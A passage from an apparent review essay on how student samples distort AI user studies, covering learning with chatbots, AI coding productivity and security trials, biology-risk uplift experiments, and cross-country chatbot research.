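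A larger experiment, reported in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), gave 85 participants at European universities either an ordinary chatbot or one of three versions that made them work harder. One version gave hints instead of answers, another set contrasting answers side by side, and the third gave explanations in the voice of the student's future self. People with the ordinary chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Those who got hints learned the most. The experiment shows that a chatbot's design matters, but because every participant had a chatbot, it doesn't show whether the ordinary version is worse than none.

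That paper's title refers to "knowledge work", and Eleftheriou and colleagues offer their findings as a blueprint for tools in fast-paced professions. But they designed the system after interviewing 16 students aged 21 to 23, whom they recruited through university connections, and they tested it on an academic concept and a logic puzzle. A professional who already knows the field may notice a superficial answer without help and find compulsory hints a waste of time.

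Eleftheriou and colleagues also appear to present one student experiment as two. They cite Kosmyna's team for the finding of lower brain engagement, then write that the MIT Media Lab, where Kosmyna works, "validated" these findings in 2025 using EEG.

### Adults outside universities

Experiments on working adults have mostly measured how well people perform while the AI is available. A few have tested how they perform afterwards without it, and Contractor and Reyes summarise four. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that customer-support agents had learned from working with an AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues found that adults with little education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. Autor and colleagues found that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar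 programming library, and those who used AI did substantially worse on a test without AI.

Only the last of these resembles the Boston finding. The others suggest that using AI at work does not always leave people less able without it, and can leave them more able. They differ from the Boston experiment in task, tool and participants, so they cannot show that non-students would have written essays differently.

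The patent lawyers are the most useful case for judging student samples because the effect varied with experience within one profession, and those who benefited had many years of it. No experiment on students could have found that difference. If students resemble either the junior or the senior lawyers, it is presumably the juniors, who gained no lasting benefit. Extending a student result to the whole profession would therefore have missed the benefit to senior lawyers.

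None of the four used the measures that made the Boston paper famous: brain connectivity, the ability to quote one's own essay, and the feeling of having written it. The evidence on these still comes mainly from students. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, no study has traced which habits prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom either. The paper describes a plan to look for cognitive debt among software developers by testing whether they can modify and explain code an AI has written for them, and to compare the results by seniority.

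## Programming with AI: students, freelancers and experienced developers

Researchers have tested AI programming tools on undergraduates, freelancers and professionals with a decade or more of experience, so programming studies show how results change with skill better than essay-writing studies do. Students finished sooner with AI help in one small experiment, but experienced developers took longer with it in a well-known trial. This difference is due partly to who took part and partly to the work they did.

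### Two early experiments on insecure code

In 2022 two teams asked whether AI assistants lead programmers to write code that attackers can exploit. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested 31 undergraduates and nine graduate students from two large US universities, and seven professionals from four companies. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short tasks. The table shows the percentage of secure answers on the five tasks the researchers analysed.

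| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3 | 21 |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12 | 29 |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36 | 50 |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21 | 14 |

The AI users did worse on four of the five tasks, yet they tended to rate their own answers as more secure than the participants without AI rated theirs. Results on the C task were mixed, and some of the AI users' secure answers solved an easier version of the problem. Each person in the group without AI accounts for seven percentage points of that group's results, so the figures in individual rows are rough.

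Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reported more reassuring results in *Lost at C*, a study of 58 undergraduate and graduate computer science students. The students wrote 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, at home, over two weeks. Those with an assistant, also built on a Codex model, produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs began in code the students wrote themselves.

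Both samples consisted mainly of students at American universities, so sampling is a poor explanation for the disagreement between Sandoval's study and Perry's. The programming language is a better one, because Perry and colleagues found no clear harm from AI on their own C task, which roughly agrees with Sandoval's result. Sandoval's participants also had two weeks and ready-made tests, while Perry's had two hours and no such tests.

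Perry and colleagues did not test whether the AI assistant affected students and professionals differently. Their statistical model controls for student status, but this only accounts for students writing more or less secure code in general. They could hardly have estimated a separate effect of AI on students, since a two-to-one split of seven professionals leaves about five with AI and two without. Their results do suggest that knowledge matters. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 25% for those without it.

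### The same password task for students, freelancers and company developers

Sandoval and colleagues defend their choice of students by citing earlier research in which students and professionals scored similarly on several measures of code quality. They also point out that computing students will soon be professional developers.

A series of experiments on password storage, all older than AI coding assistants, tests that defence more directly. Websites should store passwords in scrambled form so that a thief who copies the database cannot read them. In 2017 and 2018 a team at the University of Bonn asked 40 computer science students to program the sign-up function for a university social network. The team explicitly told half of them to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the rest. Twelve of the 20 students who were told achieved some level of security, and none of the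 other 20 did.

Of the 28 students whose solutions were insecure, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online for a similar job. The freelancers' solutions were about as good as the students', and asking for security made a significant difference for both groups. Some freelancers whose first submissions were insecure also said they would have stored passwords securely without being told. The cover story took some work, as one freelancer in a pilot assumed that the job was a student's coursework.

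The last group was developers employed by companies. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that these developers stored passwords more securely than students or freelancers did. But like the other groups, they behaved differently when nobody mentioned security, and they did better with a programming framework that had secure storage built in. Researchers who sampled only students would therefore have underestimated how securely company developers store passwords, but correctly judged whether prompts and better frameworks help. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that computing students are suitable for studying security behaviour in relative terms.

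I would put it a little more narrowly: the direction of the effect carried over, and the size may not have.

Company developers who already store passwords fairly well have less room to improve when reminded. The treatment, a sentence in the instructions or a choice of framework, was also the same for everyone. This is true of survey experiments but not of access to an AI assistant.

### Faster students and freelancers, slower experts

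In most experiments on programming speed, programmers work faster with AI. The largest speedups come from short tasks in code that is new to the programmer.

In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) asked ten undergraduates at Oregon State University to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With Copilot, which suggests code inside the programmer's editor, the students finished 35% faster and made 50% more progress. However, every student worked without Copilot first, so practice with the application may account for some of the gain. The researchers had also picked students with top marks in web development and almost no experience of AI programming tools, so the sample is unusual even for undergraduates.

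The best-known result for working programmers is similar. Peng and colleagues recruited 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) summarise that experiment in *Echoes of AI* and report their own, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java application, and the median time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI.

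That second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Borg and colleagues did not assign AI at random. To reduce the risk of participants breaking the rules, they gave AI to people who already liked working with it and withheld it from others. The two groups may therefore have differed in other respects, and the AI group did contain slightly more Java beginners. In the later, randomised phase, another 75 people extended the code from the first phase without using AI. Their speed did not differ significantly according to whether the original author had used AI.

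The result that went the other way came from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do tasks from their own to-do lists, 246 in all. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The measure was the change in time:

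S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

AI slowed the developers down by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

AI helped the ten students and hindered the 16 experts, but professional experience may not explain the difference. The students worked on a small application they had never seen, while the experts worked on projects nearly 300 times as large that they knew very well. Borg's professionals, who also worked on a small, unfamiliar application, had results much closer to the students'. This suggests that knowing the code matters more than being a professional, though only tentatively, because Borg's volunteers chose their own condition.

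Evidence within the METR trial supports this. The developers rated how familiar they were with each type of task before they knew whether they could use AI, and AI slowed them more on the familiar ones. Differences between people probably don't explain this, since the same 16 people did both kinds of task. One developer said that no AI agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised piece of code. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate, because they had too little data to test many subgroups reliably.

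Experience with AI tools explained little of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR supplied, but those who had were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. Students' supposed advantage in handling chatbots might therefore not have helped much. Work such as writing requests and checking the results took up the time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line it wrote.

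Becker and colleagues warn against generalising METR's result to all programmers, and say it is consistent with large time savings on small new projects. In early 2025, the experiments on freelancers and students would have badly misled a company that maintains a large, old system, and METR's experiment would have misled an agency that builds small websites from scratch.

### When developers will not work without AI

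METR's August 2025 follow-up study had a different sampling problem. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

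Both new estimates point towards AI saving time, but their intervals include zero. The first two rows do not cover the same group, because six of the original developers are missing from the second. The new developers came from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Based on the original trial, larger savings would be expected on those projects, but the new developers' estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

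METR itself calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because of who and what dropped out of the sample:

- More developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. These were probably the people who expected most from it.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 by hand.
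- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

The second of these is the sampling bias described by the formula, with tasks in place of people. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on the tasks developers submit and by 60% on the tasks they hold back. If they hold back one task in ten, and all tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 15%, but the trial would estimate 10%. Reweighting the submitted tasks cannot correct the estimate if none of them resemble the tasks held back.

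METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. It attributes the dropouts mostly to higher expectations of AI, but says that the lower pay probably contributed, and the data cannot separate the two. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often switched to another task while an AI agent worked on the first.

Fifty-seven developers took part when METR tried to repeat its study, but METR lost confidence that they and their tasks were typical. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* wrongly reports that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate.

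In the first trial, Becker and colleagues had already listed reluctance to give up AI as a possible source of bias, though nobody had raised it during recruitment. Afterwards, one developer said they were unlikely to join a future round for that reason. Borg's team had avoided this problem in late 2024 by letting people work as they preferred, but this meant they had no randomised comparison. METR kept the randomisation and lost some participants as a result.

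The remedies METR is considering include shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that the researchers choose. Student experiments already have most of these features. An undergraduate asked to spend two hours on a set exercise has less reason to refuse and cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI best. A student sample can therefore give a cleaner comparison than a sample of professionals, but the tasks look less like professional work.

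### Do beginners or veterans gain more?

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) studied published code instead of running an experiment. In *Who is using AI to code?*, they trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) from human-written ones, then applied it to contributions on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. To estimate the effect on output, they compared each programmer's number of commits (saved changes to a project) between quarters when that person used more AI and quarters when they used less.

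*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the final version published in the journal *Science*, covers 160,097 developers. AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, which raised output by an estimated 3.6%. The gains went to experienced developers, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit even though they used AI for more of their code. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, puts AI's share at 37% of the code of less experienced programmers and 27% of the code of experienced ones.

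So beginners used AI more but apparently gained less from it, whereas several trials have found that beginners gain more. Borg and colleagues review three trials that compared programmers by experience or proficiency, and the table lists these alongside the GitHub study.

| Participants | Work | Measure | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company | Their ordinary jobs | Tasks completed per week | Juniors |
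| About 100 participants at ANZ Bank | Set exercises in Python | Time taken | Those less proficient in Python |
| 96 Google developers | One realistic C++ task | Time taken | Seniors |
| 160,097 developers on GitHub | Their own Python projects | Commits per quarter | Experienced developers |

None of these four samples was drawn from university students, yet their results differ, so student sampling cannot explain the difference. The Google result is also uncertain, because its overall speedup of 21% was not significant once the researchers accounted for proficiency and familiarity with the task.

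The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. On a set exercise, a beginner's main obstacle may be not knowing how to write the code, which the AI can supply. In a large existing project, much of the difficulty is knowing where a change belongs and which unusual cases it must handle. The developers in METR's study complained that the AI lacked this unwritten knowledge. Someone who has it can correct the AI's mistakes, which a newcomer may not notice. On very familiar work, though, the expert may need no help, which would explain why METR's developers lost time while GitHub's experienced programmers produced more.

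Results also depend on the outcome measure. A student who finishes an exercise a third faster may stop work earlier and so make no more commits. Commits can also rise without any gain in productivity, for example if AI leads people to split their work into smaller pieces. But the measure cannot be the whole explanation, because the trial at Microsoft and the other companies also counted output and found larger gains among juniors.

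Studies also differ in what they mean by "experience". Daniotti and colleagues counted years of activity on GitHub, so a veteran bank programmer who opened an account last year looks like a beginner. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a demanding selection process and has senior colleagues to review their code, whereas a newcomer on GitHub may have had neither advantage. The GitHub study is also not a randomised trial, and Daniotti and colleagues say that their design is not optimised for finding causes. If programmers take up AI just as they start a busy new project, the estimated effect of AI may include extra commits that came from the project.

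The studies also tested different tools. Perry's and Sandoval's students used models from 2022, Borg's participants worked in late 2024, and METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. By METR's second trial, developers had agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task on their own. A student result from 2022 and a professional result from 2025 differ in both the people and the technology, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to each. Newer tools have since replaced even those used in METR's second trial.

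Studies of students could help to settle how knowing the code affects the time AI saves. Final-year students who have spent months on a team project know that project well and their classmates' projects hardly at all. Researchers could give each student tasks in their own project and in a classmate's, with AI allowed on a random half. If AI saved less time on the students' own projects, that would support METR's explanation for the slowdown, but it would not show how large the effect is for someone who has worked for five years on a million lines of code.

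## Biology safety tests: novices standing in for people who cannot be recruited

Researchers who test AI models for biological danger want to know whether a model could help an untrained person do serious harm. They can't recruit people who intend such harm, so they use volunteers, many of whom are students. In studies of programming, by contrast, a researcher who doubts that students respond like professionals can recruit professionals, with enough money.

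The researchers call these experiments human uplift studies, where "uplift" means the improvement in people's performance from access to AI. They usually give one random group of participants a model and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare the two. Demand for such studies grew as written tests of the models became less informative. In a post for METR, one of the designers of the largest laboratory trial notes that an OpenAI model from early 2025 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score does not show whether a beginner could put the model's answers into practice.

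### A population that nobody can sample

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), a paper led by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run randomised trials of this kind, many of them on biological risk. The paper distinguishes two recruitment problems. In the first, the right participants exist but cost too much. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because lawyers' time was expensive. The second is common in security research, where the people of greatest interest are "not directly recruitable at all". Researchers then use students, professionals or experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of a real adversary.

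In terms of the bias formula, a legal researcher can find out roughly what lawyers are like (p) and could hire thirty of them to check whether the effect (t) is the same. Neither is possible for would-be attackers. Nobody knows how many have studied biology, how old they are or how many work alone, and nobody can measure what a model does for them. Reweighting can't help either, because it needs overlap between the sample and the target group, and no sample contains anyone with the intent that defines this group. Safety screening deliberately makes participants even less like attackers. In its 2024 study, described below, OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check.

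*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out Amazon's rules for tests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For biology, a participant must have passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but must not have completed a degree in the field. This nearly describes an undergraduate, so by this definition students have a suitable level of education and are also cheap to recruit. The rule does not cover motive, patience or money, which are presumably the ways a student and an attacker differ most.

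### OpenAI's study of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Specialists who didn't know who had used the model marked everyone's written answers on a ten-point scale.

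GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the PhDs and 0.25 among the student-level participants. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, so the apparently larger gain among trained people than among beginners may not be due to their training. The PhDs had a research version that answered risky questions directly. The students had the standard version, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, against about 1% for the PhDs. The student group was also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

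### The 153 novices in Boston

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had participants work in a real laboratory instead of giving written answers. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Volunteers had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol.

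They also had to be free for 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week for eight weeks, in the morning or the afternoon. Few people with an ordinary job could agree to that, but a student on summer holiday could, so the timetable would have favoured students even if the advertisements had reached everyone equally.

Hong and colleagues describe 81% of the 153 participants as undergraduates. This figure may include some people who were not studying, because it matches the 124 whose highest qualification was below a bachelor's degree, 22 of whom had only a high school diploma. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary, describes most participants as science and engineering students working towards a bachelor's degree. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so many of these novices knew some biology but were new to laboratory work.

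All participants had four hours of chatbot training before random assignment. After that, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters, and 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was success at the three core tasks among the five. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9).

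That interval excludes the gain of about 22 points that the team planned for, but not a smaller one that might still matter. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 10%.

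Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so success would not show that somebody could manage a whole project alone. They also expect both the models and novices' skill with them to improve, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They don't mention among the study's limitations that the participants were mostly students from one city.

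### Would a determined person get more help, or less?

In a safety test, underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it. If volunteers gain less from a model than a determined person would, the developer may release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe, whereas overestimating the risk leads only to unnecessary precautions.

A trial with less determined volunteers can understate or overstate how much AI would help an attacker. The trial measures the difference between people with AI and people without it, and determination helps both groups. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, volunteers who would succeed 5% of the time without it rise to 7%, a gain of 2 points. More determined people who would succeed 40% of the time rise to 56%, a gain of 16 points, so here the volunteers understate the help. If determined people would succeed 90% of the time without the model,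 they can gain at most 10 points, and if they would always succeed, they gain nothing.

Five traits seem most likely to separate volunteers from the people of concern. The table shows what each study recorded about them.

| Trait | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | No measure reported | Questionnaires on self-confidence and perfectionism, but none on motivation for the task |
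| Time | Time taken, within a five-hour limit | Time to success, within 156 hours |
| Persistence | No measure reported | Attendance and number of attempts |
| Prior skill | PhD or student level | Biology experience and a reasoning test |
| Practice with AI | Frequency of earlier use | Self-reported earlier experience |

Researchers have tried to imitate an attacker's motivation, with doubtful success. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history and reasons for wanting to do harm, but a persona doesn't make a volunteer want to do it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) suggest that pay could imitate motivation, but warn that it might attract people who care mainly about the money. It is hard to guess whether tests on less motivated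 volunteers overstate or understate how much a model would help an attacker, because a driven person would question the model more patiently but would also search the internet more thoroughly without it.

The five-hour limit in OpenAI's study probably mattered little for the written questions, since 98 of the 100 participants finished within it. The time limit in the laboratory trial is more of a concern, especially because Hong and colleagues forbade participants to study the subject outside the sessions. The AI group succeeded at one task about six days sooner than the internet group. With more months, the internet group might have caught up, in which case the trial overstated the lasting benefit. But the AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. If more time had let them turn that lead into finished work, the trial understated the benefit.

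As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the number of participants with AI should be about one divided by the probability that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. The rule is lenient, because if one participant in a hundred would succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing a success. A hundred people who each try for a few weeks also aren't equivalent to one person who keeps learning from failures.

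Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and 128 of their 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. On the task where AI helped most clearly, it raised the success rate by 17 percentage points among these regular attenders and by 14 among all participants. The ratios of success rates were close, at 1.28 and 1.25. As in the invented example above, people with a higher starting rate gained more points from nearly the same proportional help. But regular attendance is a weak proxy for an attacker's persistence, and the team counted people who dropped out as failures, which lowers the gain in the full group.

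**Prior skill.** Participants who took a reasoning test at the end of the trial scored about 115 on average, higher than roughly 84% of people (the norm is 100 and the standard deviation 15). High scorers succeeded more often on the one task that Hong and colleagues could analyse this way, so the trial's overall success rates are probably higher than a group with average scores would achieve. The team found no sign that the effect of AI depended on reasoning or biology experience, but the estimates were very imprecise. The reasoning estimate is compatible with AI's benefit (measured in odds) more than halving or more than doubling with each standard deviation increase in score.

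The eligibility rule also kept out anyone with real laboratory training. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who have some expertise but lack one particular piece of knowledge. The METR post argues that studying threats from such people requires trials with expert teams, which are harder to recruit.

When researchers expect volunteers to understate the danger, the reason they give most often is lack of practice with AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a complete novice would gain little from AI, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The evidence from the two studies gives this idea little support, though it is too thin to refute it. About half of OpenAI's student group used language models every day, but prior use had no detectable effect on accuracy. In the Boston trial, people with more AI experience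 seemed to benefit slightly less, though chance could explain this. People who used the models more heavily didn't do significantly better either.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI did much better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some tests. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with partners, some participants had earlier experience evaluating or prompting models. That might have helped, but the tasks also differed, because a model can supply much of the answer to a question on a screen, while the Boston participants had to do the work by hand.

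### Who should take part

According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining the target population by expertise and familiarity with AI, and lists heavy reliance on convenience samples among the threats to external validity. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest measuring AI skill at recruitment, balancing it between the groups, or training all participants first, as the Boston team did.

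Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is "probably impossible" and expect most studies to use college students. They recommend recording participants' characteristics in detail to show how different people use the model. Their ten participants were laboratory employees without relevant experience. Four of the five with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with three of the five without it. Groups of five are too small to show whether employees respond differently from students.

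A more informative design would give beginners and trained biologists the same model and tasks. Active Site mentions PhD students as a possible next group. If the trained group gained much more, the Boston result would be a poor guide to the danger from people with some expertise. If both groups gained about the same, prior skill would be less of a worry. Researchers can make this comparison for skill and for practice with AI because they can recruit people at both ends of the range, but they can't do so for intent to cause harm.

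## Studies in many countries that still recruit the highly educated

Most of the experiments described so far recruited in a single country, often the United States, and 73% of the samples at CHI come from Western countries. Recruiting in more countries makes a sample more varied by nationality, but not by education if the new participants are also students. If a researcher adds 200 students in Nairobi and 200 in São Paulo to 200 in Boston, the gap between s and p in the bias formula shrinks for nationality but stays the same for education, because everyone in the sample is still a student.

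How much recruiting students distorts a comparison between countries depends on how those students differ from their compatriots. If Kenyan students are more like students in Boston than other Kenyans are, a study that recruits students in both places will make the two countries look more alike than they are. The best evidence that students differ in this way comes from a study of values that did not involve AI.

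### Graduates and Western values

White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, used World Values Survey data on the beliefs, values and behaviour of 268,992 people in 95 countries, collected between 2005 and 2022. Within each country, they split people into higher and lower groups by education, and separately by income and by self-rated social status. They then measured how culturally distant each group was from other countries.

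Their measure is the cultural fixation index, which Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) adapted from evolutionary biology. Biologists use the original index to measure how much two populations differ genetically. In the cultural version, survey questions take the place of genes, and the possible answers take the place of gene variants. The index is the part of all the variation in answers that lies between the groups and not within them. For a single yes-or-no question and two groups that count equally, it is

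distance = (a − b)² / (4m(1 − m))

where a and b are the shares of each group that answer yes, and m is halfway between them. The distance is 0 if the same share says yes in both groups, and 1 if everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no. The full measure combines many questions.

White and Muthukrishna found that more educated people were culturally closer to WEIRD countries, such as the English-speaking countries and those of Western Europe. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), a summary from Muthukrishna's university, reports, for example, that Russians with little education were culturally very distant from Americans, while Russians with a degree were much closer. In 70% of the countries, highly educated people were statistically significantly closer to the United States than people with little education. With about 2,800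 people per country on average, even a fairly small difference can be significant, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how strong the pattern is.

Education had no significant association with closeness to China, Russia or India. This counts against the idea that education makes people more familiar with powerful countries in general.

Income and self-rated status did not show the pattern either. Under modernisation theories, income should have mattered, because people's values become more individualist as they grow richer. A researcher who filled a quota for every income band, but only with graduates, would still have the problem.

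Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems everywhere still reflect their Western origins and teach values along with lessons. *Worldwide divergence of values*, another study of the same survey, also suggests that education may spread Western values. Part of the association could instead arise because people with individualist values stay in education longer. This hardly matters when choosing participants, because graduates are unrepresentative in either case.

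White and Muthukrishna infer that samples of students or graduates over-represent WEIRD values even when they are drawn from many countries. Muthukrishna told LSE that researchers who compare students in Nairobi or São Paulo with students in New York "may be dramatically underestimating how different those cultures actually are". White says in York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) that highly educated people still vary a lot around the world, but that "the diversity has shifted in the direction of being more Western".

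Invented figures for one survey question show how this could happen.

| | United States | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who agree | 70% | 50% |
| Everyone else who agrees | 60% | 20% |
| Graduates' share of adults | 40% | 10% |
| All adults who agree | 64% | 23% |

The two populations differ by 41 points, but a researcher who compares only their graduates finds a gap of 20. The cultural distance formula gives 0.17 for the full populations and 0.04 for the graduates, about a quarter as much.

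The example depends on a degree going with a shift of 30 points in Country B but only 10 in the United States. If the shift were 10 points in both, graduates would differ by 40 points and the populations by 43, so comparing students would capture almost all of the difference. Graduates elsewhere are closer to the United States than their compatriots are, but this does not show whether equal or unequal shifts are typical, because American graduates also differ from other Americans.

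There is also some evidence for the opposite. *Can education change the world?*, which covered 139,991 people in 96 national samples, concludes that education amplifies the differences in liberal values between developed and developing countries. Liberal values here mean putting freedom and self-expression ahead of authority, religion and economic security. If that is right, comparing students would exaggerate the gap between countries on those values. Both findings can be true, since graduates in poorer countries may move towards Western values while Western graduates move further in the same direction. The studies also used different measures. So it seems safer to say that student samples misrepresent cultural differences than that they always understate them.

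White and Muthukrishna measured people's values, not how they use chatbots, so their result bears on an AI study only if the study's outcome depends on values. The time it takes to fix a bug is unlikely to depend on them, but whether people trust a chatbot, or which answer about abortion they prefer, is much more likely to.

### A humanlike chatbot in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), all at Google at the time of the study, asked whether making a chatbot seem more human leads people to use it more and trust it more, as many writers on AI ethics fear. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports their study of 3,500 people. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human.

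In the first experiment, 1,100 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for four or five minutes about food, cooking and similar subjects. Two hundred were in the United States, and 100 were in each of Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and 3.98 in the other six countries.

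Schimmelpfennig and colleagues noticed this grouping only after seeing the data. It separates richer countries from poorer ones more clearly than it separates Western from non-Western ones. Ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States, measured on the index that White and Muthukrishna used, but with only ten countries the correlation (0.52) was not significant.

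The second experiment tested the effects of two chatbot features on 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The first feature was the chatbot's manner and appearance. The humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied its response speed. The second was its sociability, meaning how warm and empathetic its replies were and whether they aimed to build a relationship. Each person got one of the four combinations.

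The researchers measured trust with a game as well as questions. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. That amount was tripled, and the AI then decided how much to return.

| Outcome, all six countries together | Most humanlike version compared with least humanlike |
|---|---|
| Humanlike rating (1–5) | 0.39 points higher |
| Number of messages sent | Higher by 0.25 standard deviations |
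| Points sent to the AI in the trust game | No difference |

The humanlike design made people chat more but did not make them risk more money on the AI. Some effects differed by country. In Brazil, the humanlike chatbot made people write more, want to use it again, see it more as a friend and report more trust. In Japan, the version with the humanlike manner but without the extra warmth lowered people's desire to use it again, how much they saw it as a friend and their reported trust.

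A reversal like this would make a single-country study misleading, but the evidence for it is weak. Each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, while the pooled effect on messages was 0.25. Six countries, six outcomes and three humanlike versions make 108 estimates, of which about five would be significant by chance alone. The outcomes are also related, so chance results would tend to cluster. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and do not draw firm conclusions about any country.

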